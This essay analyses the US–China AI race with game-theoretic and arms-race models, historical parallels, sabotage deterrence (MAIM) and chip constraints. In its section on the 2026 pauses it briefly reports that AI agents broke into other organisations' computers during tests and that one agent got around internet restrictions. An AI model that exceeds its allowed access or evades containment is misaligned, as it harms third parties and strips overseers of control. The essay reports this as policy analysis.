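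The United States is not in that position if its lead is about seven months. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months, as saying that "every month counts". Under the table's assumptions he is right, since one retained month is worth between 2.4 and 2.9 points across his range. If unreleased models make the true lead nine months rather than seven, three extra months are still worth 6.8 points, compared with 7.8.

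The value of a longer lead also depends on σ. If σ were six months, a one-year lead would already give the preferred side a 98% chance of winning, and three more months would add less than two percentage points. If σ were 24 months, three more months would add almost three points even if the preferred side already led by two years.

The bell curve may also understate how often a side with a long lead loses. A side two years ahead would probably lose only through something drastic, such as a war or a national ban on large training runs. A curve fitted to ordinary delays gives such events too little weight. But that doesn't make speed much more valuable, because an extra three months would rarely make up for a disaster that cost a side two years.

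### Leads that make the rival give up

The table covers only the case where the rival keeps trying. If the rival gave up because it had fallen further behind, a small gain in speed could be worth far more than a few percentage points. Economists have studied this possibility in patent races since the 1980s.

In a 1983 model by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, a firm slightly behind its rival drops out at once. They called this effect ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They showed that it depends on whether leapfrogging is possible, meaning that the firm behind could at some point have less expected time left to the discovery than its rival. A firm that can never get ahead has little reason to keep paying for research.

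Leapfrogging is possible if the research has several stages, because a firm that is behind can get lucky in one stage and start the next one ahead. It is also possible if firms learn about each other's progress late, because a follower can then speed up unnoticed. In both cases the follower still has a chance of winning, so it keeps competing and the leader has to keep up its effort.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled how hard each side would work in a race without luck. Two players take turns to pay for steps towards a finish line. If one is close enough to finish in a single worthwhile move, it will do so, and the other would waste its money by trying to catch up. Both can foresee this from earlier positions by reasoning backwards from the end, so one player gives up early. This is usually the one behind, unless it values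 the prize much more or can move more cheaply. The other can then finish at the pace it would choose if it were alone.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) models a race in which progress is partly random, so a follower has some chance of recovering and may keep going. In the simpler versions of the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together.

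If AI development resembled these models, a growing lead would make the rival work less. The reaction share would then be negative, and each month gained would add more than a month to the lead. An advocate of racing could reasonably cite this as a benefit that the bell curve leaves out. But in the same models the leader also works less as its lead grows, because it has less to gain from more effort.

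There is little sign that the present gap discourages Chinese laboratories. They were at least four months behind on Epoch's measure throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, yet they released DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 between April and July 2026. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, counts more than 1,100 large language models in China and thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Firms that expected to gain nothing from second place would be leaving such a market. A laboratory six months behind can still find customers, especially if its models are cheap, whereas a patent goes only to the winner. A two-year gap might discourage laboratories more, but nobody has observed a gap that long.

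The evidence on leapfrogging is mixed. Stanford's report says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while on Epoch's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Neither finding settles whether China could overtake, because leapfrogging in the economists' sense depends on how much time each side needs to finish, not on current scores. A laboratory with weaker models but a better method might already be the favourite without outsiders knowing. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should use a larger σ, which makes extra months less valuable when the lead is short and more valuable when it is long.

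### When being first is not enough

Someone who wants the preferred side to race even with a long lead can answer that the table counts the wrong thing. If the aim is a decisive strategic advantage, arriving a week before the rival may achieve nothing. Suppose that winning requires a margin of at least m months. The preferred side's chance of winning is then

P = Φ((L − m) / σ)

The next table keeps the seven-month lead and the twelve-month uncertainty. It also gives the rival's chance of arriving first by the same margin.

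| Margin needed | Preferred side's chance | After gaining three months | Rival's chance | After preferred side gains three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 79.8% | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 months | 63.1% | 72.0% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| 12 months | 33.8% | 43.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| 24 months | 7.8% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 36 months | 0.8% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If winning takes a twelve-month margin, three more months raise the preferred side's chance of winning from 34% to 43%, a larger gain than they add to its chance of being first. The effect is stronger for a side that is already far ahead. A side with a two-year lead that also needs a two-year margin has an even chance of winning, so three more months add almost ten points, instead of the one point they would add if it only had to be first. A distant leader therefore gains almost nothing from speed only if the margin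 it needs is much shorter than its lead.

But under the same assumption, the rival is less of a threat. A rival that is seven months behind has only a 6% chance of arriving a full year ahead, and extending the lead by three months lowers that chance by little more than two percentage points. In about 60% of cases neither side leads by a year, and neither dominates. So if dominating takes a one-year lead, more speed is worth a good deal to someone who wants the preferred side to dominate, but not much to someone who only wants to stop the rival from dominating. The two sides could need different leads, since a government more willing to use force might need a shorter one.

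Copying also reduces the benefit of extra speed more when winning requires a minimum lead, because even a rival that only copies can keep the leader from getting a year ahead. If the preferred side keeps only 30% of the three months it gains, its chance of leading by twelve months rises from 34% to just under 37%.

### How large a margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that the margin needed is one to three years, or perhaps a few months if AI improves itself quickly, which covers almost the whole table. If the margin is three months, an American lead of seven months is enough more often than not. If it is three years, the United States has less than a 1% chance of achieving it, and adding three months to its lead would make little difference.

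Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing imagine a level of AI that gives its owner dominance over everyone below it, even a rival just one level behind. They consider it at least as plausible that dominance grows with the size of the lead. A side at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If dominance requires a certain gap in capability, the lead needed in months depends on the speed of progress. At one level a month, a fifteen-level gap is a fifteen-month lead. If AI systems took over the research and produced ten levels a month, the same gap would be a six-week lead, and a side seven months ahead would have more than enough.

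Aschenbrenner's shorter figure relies on that kind of acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that it could open a large gap quickly, but argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems. A government that does not control its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. They add that a rival facing defeat might sabotage data centres or attack them with missiles, in which case a growing lead could provoke an attack that ends it.

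The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give a different reason for expecting a long margin. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of Ding and Dafoe's 2023 work, the history of earlier general-purpose technologies makes it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. On this view, m includes the time needed to build factories and fill arsenals. Faster AI research would shorten that time only if the AI could also speed up construction and manufacturing.

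None of these arguments yields a number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, which makes it equal to the payoff when neither side races. If the rival holds back, racing is then no better than holding back too. They admit that the adjustment is crude, and the result depends heavily on its size, because at 3.5 racing alone would still beat mutual restraint. Their reasons support a lower payoff, but not specifically 3.

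Even a long enough lead is of no use to a government that will not act on it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates what the United States would do with a year or two of supremacy while China, now certain that the technology is possible, hurried to build its own. The United States could hack or bomb Chinese AI programmes, or buy China off by licensing the technology to it. It could also just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern compares this with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Striking Moscow first, as the mathematician John von Neumann urged, might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but it was never going to happen. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

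An advocate might answer that the AI systems would find a better option. Gwern anticipates this answer and says it is not a plan if the government would refuse every workable option. If there is a one-in-four chance that American leaders would use a decisive margin to stop China from catching up, raising the chance of having that margin from 34% to 43% adds only slightly more than two percentage points to the chance of lasting dominance.

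### Spending a lead instead of extending it

A lead can also give a side time to be careful, without dominating anyone. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to raise serious national security concerns. It expects China to have an equally capable model about six months later. In those six months, American companies and agencies can fix software that the Chinese model might otherwise attack. Dario Amodei similarly wants to use the lead to slow development. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that they should keep that lead as large as possible to have "breathing room".

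The curve that gives the value of extending a lead also gives the loss from giving part of it up. With σ at twelve months, giving up three months lowers the chance of being first from 98% to 96% for a side that is two years ahead, and from 72% to 63% for a side that is seven months ahead. Advice to use up some of the lead rather than lengthen it is therefore much easier to follow with a two-year lead than with the one the United States appears to have.

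Those estimates assume that the rival carries on at its old pace. If much of the preferred side's progress normally leaks to the rival, slowing down also slows the rival. With a retained share of 30%, a three-month slowdown shortens the lead by only about a month and lowers the preferred side's chance of arriving first by less than three percentage points. ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on American companies' compute or research methods to erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If the companies instead kept developing at full speed and held new models back for longer before release, the true gap might not shrink at all.

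The retained share may differ, however, between speeding up and slowing down. A government alarmed into a crash programme when its opponent speeds up may not cancel it when the opponent slows down.

It is also unclear who would decide that a lead was long enough to allow a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer, though they wanted tighter controls on China first. She thinks the lead they have in mind depends more on anxiety than on benchmarks, because people suspect that China has hidden advantages in talent, electricity or data. She considers most of these fears mistaken. On talent, for example, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found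 that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Under the bell curve assumption, a side needs a lead of about 1.64 times σ to be 95% sure of arriving first. That is 20 months if σ is twelve months, and 10 months if σ is six. To be equally sure of winning by at least a year, it would need twelve more months of lead in either case. A seven-month lead would give 95% confidence only if σ were about four months or less and any margin of victory were enough.

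## How rivals respond when one side speeds up

A rival that sees its opponent speed up may find more money, people and chips, which cancels part of the opponent's gain. It may also slow down because it no longer expects to win, or attack its opponent's data centres.

### The spiral in equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, devised the standard model of an arms race in the years before the Second World War. He was describing military spending, but the equations suit any effort that one side makes partly because of the other's. Let x be the preferred side's yearly effort and y the rival's. In their simplest form, the equations are

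change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's effort, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own effort limits it. The terms g and h represent each side's motives that don't depend on what the other is doing, such as profit or ambition.

Suppose k and l are both 0.3, a and b are both 0.5, and g and h are both 20. Each side's effort then stays at 100. If the preferred side adopts a policy of racing, g rises from 20 to 30, while the rival's own motives stay the same.

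| Years after the change | Preferred side's effort | Rival's effort | Rival's increase as a share of the preferred side's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 115 | 103 | 20% |
| 3 | 118.4 | 106 | 33% |
| 5 | 123.1 | 110.6 | 46% |
| Eventually | 131.3 | 118.8 | 60% |

The rival eventually matches 60% of the preferred side's increase, which is l divided by b. The preferred side also ends up working harder than it planned. Its effort would have levelled off at 120 if the rival had not reacted, but it rises another 11 units, to 131, because the preferred side responds to the rival's increase.

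The rival's delay in responding matters as much as the size of its final response. If the race ended after three years, the preferred side would have put in about 43 extra units of work and the rival 9, about a fifth as much. A rival that reacts strongly but slowly can therefore still lose ground in a short race.

The spiral never settles if reactions are stronger, so that k times l is greater than a times b. If k and l are 0.6 and both sides start from a steady level, a single push of 10 units by one side leaves both about 6 units higher within two years, so neither has gained on the other. That excess then grows by 10% a year on both sides until something outside the equations, such as a budget or a shortage of chips, stops it.

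Richardson thought his equations fitted the arms spending of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913, but those years provide only a few data points. He also warned that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments and companies do try to anticipate each other, so later writers have mostly used game theory.

### RAND's game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is somewhere between zero and 50%. The preferred side's chance of being first is therefore:

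| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred side keeps to baseline | 50% | x |
| Preferred side accelerates | 1 − x | 50% |

The country that reaches advanced AI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe. A country therefore gains by accelerating alone only if (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected benefit from its better chance of being first, is larger than c.

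If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%, the expected benefit is 1.6. When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would get 6 by holding back and only 5 by racing. When c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 4.6 instead of 6, so neither wants to start. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, since it gets 3 instead of 1.4. Both countries face the danger once the rival has accelerated, so accelerating in response only changes who is likely to be first.

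The game can be used to argue for or against racing. If the rival matches the acceleration, the preferred side's chance of reaching advanced AI first returns to 50%, so it gains nothing by racing. If the rival would have accelerated anyway, holding back lowers the preferred side's chance from 50% to x.

To choose between these conclusions, one needs to know what the rival would do in each case. Let q₁ be the probability that the rival accelerates if the preferred side does, and q₀ the probability that it accelerates if the preferred side holds back. The preferred side's chance of being first is 0.5q₁ + (1 − x)(1 − q₁) if it accelerates, and xq₀ + 0.5(1 − q₀) if it does not. Subtracting one from the other gives

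gain from accelerating = (0.5 − x) × (1 − (q₁ − q₀))

The difference q₁ − q₀ is how much the preferred side's racing raises the probability that the rival accelerates, so it plays the same role here as the reaction share. With x at 30%, racing adds 20 percentage points to the preferred side's chance of reaching advanced AI first if the rival's choice does not depend on the preferred side's. It adds nothing if the rival would always race in response and never otherwise. If the rival has a 90% chance of accelerating in response and a 60% chance otherwise, racing adds 14 points.

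Racing gives the preferred side the same 20-point gain whether its rival is certain to race or certain not to. The gain disappears if racing provokes the rival into racing too. So "China will race anyway" is a good argument for racing only because "anyway" means that China's decision doesn't depend on what the other side does.

Abraham and colleagues cannot measure provocation with this version of the game, because neither country sees the other's choice before making its own. That makes q₁ equal to q₀ by assumption. They come closer with a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Both countries can then hold back under the threat that if either accelerates, both will accelerate permanently. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint brings higher returns than mutual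 racing. If both countries expect AGI in the next round, the threat is weak because there is little time left to carry it out. The threat also works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

The game assumes that the two sides start even, but a side that is already ahead also gains nothing by accelerating if its rival matches it month for month. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that accelerating might not help even without a matching response, since it could cause accidents and a public backlash that slows development.

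### When rivals slow down instead

In Richardson's equations, a rival never slows down because the other side speeds up. According to Gan, companies competing for a market sometimes might. Gan works out how laboratories respond when one of them holds back, using a model in which they compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe.

When one laboratory slows, the others become more likely to win the prize, and this pulls them in two directions. In a field of three or more, a better chance brings each of them closer to even odds, where an extra month of head start makes the most difference. That is a reason to speed up. But each of them now also expects to be worth more, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, and that is a reason to slow down. If Π is the prize, B is what each laboratory is worth without it, and N is the number of laboratories, then starting from a level race the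 others slow when

Π / B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. With two laboratories the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always follows. With three the prize has to be more than three times B, and with four more than eight times. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in a race between two than in a crowded industry. The same rule covers acceleration: where rivals would copy a slowdown, they would also copy a sprint.

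Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a prize of exactly three times B, so when one laboratory makes a small change, the others don't respond. When one makes a large cut, the others slow down only slightly. The delays below come from applying his formula for arrival times to the research shares he reports. All three laboratories start with half their compute in research and arrive after 18 months.

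| Restrained laboratory's research share | Its delay | Rivals' research share | Rivals' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 months | 46% | 0.5 months |
| 5% | 15.1 months | 44% | 0.7 months |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 35% | 2.1 months |

The rivals slow by about one month for every 20 to 25 months that the restrained laboratory gives up. This helps the case for racing, since a laboratory that holds back alone falls behind and hardly delays the arrival of advanced AI. But the figures are only an illustration, because they depend on Gan's assumption that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

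Gan's equations also imply that a laboratory's response to a competitor speeding up depends on its own chance of winning. With his baseline prize, the laboratory slows down if that chance is below one in three and speeds up if it is higher. The patent-race models had a similar result, in which a distant follower tries less hard. An American push might therefore lead a Chinese laboratory to slow down if it was far behind and speed up if it was close.

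In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one pace and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms can advance their capabilities. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

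The model has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, the firm behind races until it catches up, while the leader may keep advancing for a time and then wait. Once the firms are level, they stop until safety research catches up, provided they are not too far ahead of it, and then advance at its pace.

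Which patterns are possible depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, both permanent pacing and racing whatever happens are possible. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

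Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a leader considers waiting for its rival. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader does best by waiting. If the rival would keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. The firms' capabilities and the danger are the same in both cases. The rival also races in both cases while it is behind, so seeing China hurry to catch up is poor evidence of what it would do after drawing level.

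Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after a delay of L months. If the firm secretly works at full speed while its rival keeps to a fraction g of that speed, it builds a lead worth L(1 − g) months of full-speed work before the rival finds out. With a four-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead is two months of such work. Whatever the delay, restraint fails when the level of danger is low and holds when it is high. At levels in between, a firm gains by cheating once the delay exceeds a certain length.

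For someone who wants to race, the same result means that a rival cannot react to a speedup until it notices one. A laboratory that quietly improves its methods gains time before its rivals respond, whereas a government that announces a Manhattan Project for AI may provoke a response before the project has saved any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

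### The bomb and the missile gap

The United States raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which was hardly competing. Refugee physicists warned Washington in 1939 that Germany might build one. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of most of the research. The American army took over the American programme only later that year, and the Manhattan Project went on to cost about two billion dollars. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

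Several of the project's scientists later came to believe that it had been incautious largely because of wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). In terms of the RAND game, q₀ was close to zero: Germany would not have been first even if the Americans had taken their time. The Americans could not have known that in 1942, and a German bomb would have been a disaster, so their decision to hurry was reasonable, though it became less so after Strasbourg.

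Germany did not speed up in response, partly because it knew so little about the American project. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, did respond. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the two countries must be working on a bomb. The Soviet project stayed small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to make it a top priority. With help from spies, it succeeded in four years. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but American success determined when it started in earnest, so an account of how countries respond to racing has to include those that were not in the race when it began.

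During the missile gap scare, the United States reacted to a Soviet acceleration that had not happened. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy's administration still went ahead with a large expansion, and the United States had more than 1,000 land-based missiles by 1967.

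In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the US nuclear build-up, gave the classic account of how rivals in an arms race respond to each other. He said the United States had built more weapons than it needed because it was uncertain about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. He said this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race.

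Later writers doubted that the two sides had responded to each other so directly. The American land-based force stopped growing in 1967, but the Soviet force overtook it, reaching about 1,500 missiles by the early 1970s. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, complained that the Soviet Union built whether the United States was building or cutting. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American agencies had underestimated Soviet deployments for much of the 1960s, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen rather than spiralled upward. Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe, in their history for the Pentagon, also rejected the idea that either country had developed its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other.

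In Richardson's terms, these critics think that g and h, the motives that do not depend on the rival, were large. Their view supports the claim that China will race anyway. The missile gap supports that claim less, because Washington reacted to what it believed about Soviet missiles. If Beijing reacts in the same way, speeches about winning the race could provoke a Chinese effort without speeding up American AI.

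The Soviet Union took most of a decade to catch up with the United States in missiles. AI companies can probably respond faster, as Google did within about eighteen months of ChatGPT's release. But if advanced AI is only two or three years away, even a determined response might come too late to change who gets there first.

### Is China already racing?

Evidence that China is holding back would weaken the case for racing. The United States would have less reason to hurry, and China could speed up more in response if it did.

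In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing to build AGI. They say that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent and expect current methods to fall short of it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. Their AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, as part of a move away from growth based on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. They conclude that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

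Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race between countries had begun by 2025, and they point to three more conditions they would not expect in a real race. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models.

Some analysts of Chinese policy disagree. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project within the Communist Party's technology planning. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped set up in 2020. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the rise of DeepSeek confirmed a race to AGI, and that the Chinese government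 shares the goal of reaching AGI with the country's companies and institutes.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as an argument between a believer and a sceptic, shows how hard it is to tell from official statements whether China is racing. The sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that a government that was racing would say exactly that, to avoid alarming the Americans.

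Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. It finds that Chinese companies are also hurrying to build world-class models but talk less about AGI, although Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba are exceptions. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) nevertheless describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

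One episode comes close to testing how China would respond to a change in the American pace. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Within days the state-owned Bank of China announced a five-year plan to provide a trillion yuan of support for the AI industry, one of the Chinese measures cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The timing looks like a response, but the bank is unlikely to have put the plan together in a few days, so Stargate may have affected the date of the announcement more than the amount.

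The evidence that the United States is reacting to China is better. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that a wish to secure an American lead in AGI reportedly helped motivate the Biden administration's export controls. According to an account reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, senior Biden officials said privately that they had calculated every move and every risk to keep China from getting there first. Companies encouraged this thinking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of its writers also works with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not an independent check on his view of China, but the companies' interest in the argument is clear.

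On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing supports some work on AGI but has not started a crash programme for advanced AI. Advocates of racing who put the reaction share near zero assume that China could not increase its effort, which none of these sources shows. China's shortage of advanced chips may limit any increase. It is also unproven that American speed would set off an all-out Chinese effort. American companies have been racing each other since 2022 and, on this evidence, have not yet provoked one.

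### The pauses of 2026

Companies that slow down give some idea of how rivals respond to a change of pace. Two of the leaders did so in 2026, after discovering that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

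Competitors of the companies that paused continued to release models. 9to5Mac reported that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported a test model from DeepSeek on 21 August. This is weak evidence that they ignored the pauses, because they had presumably trained both models before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. The pauses were also too short and too partial to give a competitor much reason to change its plans, and OpenAI began to release its next flagship model on 3 September.

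The rivals who backed Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September did so quickly. Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI. ETV Bharat reported remarks in which Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. By signing, the other companies matched Anthropic's openness to inspection. But as Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

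The inspection could still matter later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models shortens the delay L, which makes it easier for firms to restrain each other. So far there is little such restraint. OpenAI paused most training of its most capable models in late September, but the Press Trust of India reported that it did so because another agent had got around internet restrictions. Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September. None of these events shows a company slowing down because a competitor had.

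### Sabotage as a response

A rival that cannot keep up may try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, builds a strategy on this possibility. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals would derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They think sabotage would cost a threatened state less than a huge investment in a race of its own, and be less likely to fail. They argue that no state would race ahead, because every state would expect its rivals to respond this way.

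Sabotage shrinks the lead, as a matching effort does, but it delays the arrival of advanced AI instead of bringing it forward. Suppose the preferred side is seven months ahead and speeds up by three months, and the rival responds with an attack that sets it back five. The lead falls to five months, and advanced AI arrives two months later than if the preferred side had not sped up. If an attack would delay the preferred side by twelve months, a three-month gain lengthens the expected lead only if racing raises the chance of an attack by less than 25 percentage points.

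Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of deterrence deserves study but doubt it would last. Attacks on large data centres do not stop progress in algorithms and chips, so developers would eventually need less concentrated computing power to reach the same capabilities. Few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Defences may also improve, because a well-protected AI project could use its own systems to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, the rival's remaining option would be a missile strike.

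A government that threatens missile strikes might attack by mistake, wrongly believing that its opponent was training a dangerous system in a particular building, especially if the opponent had begun to hide its work. The threat also deters only leaders who think their rival considers advanced AI dangerous or decisive enough to risk a war over, and some leaders may not think so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to further doubts about the stability of MAIM in work by Abecassis, by Rehman and colleagues, and by Wildeford and Delaney. They add that a race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say whether a race or the missile threat is more dangerous.

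## When the rival lacks the chips to keep up

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. In the spring of 2026 it began raising $7.4 billion, and The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the change. This looks like a reaction to American speed, but it may not achieve much. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company could not train a model as large as the world's biggest even if it spent all the new money on computing power. Zhang reports the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them.

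A rival's lack of chips is the best argument that racing can change who reaches advanced AI first. If China cannot buy or make enough chips, its reaction share stays small however alarmed its leaders are. Suppose the leakage share is 30%. A rival that matches 60%, as in the Richardson example, leaves the preferred side with 10% of each month it gains. A rival with the same motives but too few chips might match only 10%, leaving 60%. If the preferred side is seven months ahead and the uncertainty is twelve months, three months of extra speed would add almost five percentage points to its chance of being first against the rival short of chips, and less than one point against the other.

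### What a shortage of chips prevents

The number of calculations it takes to train a model is roughly

calculations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the part of the model that processes each token, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, applies the rule to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, LongCat needed about 10^25 calculations. A model like Kimi K3 would need slightly more than twice as many. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would take 49 days to train such a model, or from 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and breakdowns. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could finish in about five days.

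A six-week delay would not usually lose a race. Having fewer chips is a bigger problem before the final run, when developers train smaller models to find out which ideas work. The final run may use a fifth or less of a project's compute, according to Cunningham. A lab with a tenth of its competitor's chips can run only about a tenth as many experiments of a given size, so it either finds improvements later or borrows them.

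Chips also limit how many AI workers a side can run. DeepSeek reportedly has 16,000 Huawei chips, which Cunningham thinks could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the company's smaller model. He estimates customer demand at 3 to 10 trillion. Serving those customers leaves less capacity for AI systems working on DeepSeek's own research.

### American and Chinese shares

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the rated performance of a given set of chips. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million. In the table below, the compute and revenue figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the chip output figures come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei. The investment figures come from the website *US vs China*, which takes them from Stanford's AI Index.

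| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| AI revenue of leading developers | 100 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | about 10 (six firms) |

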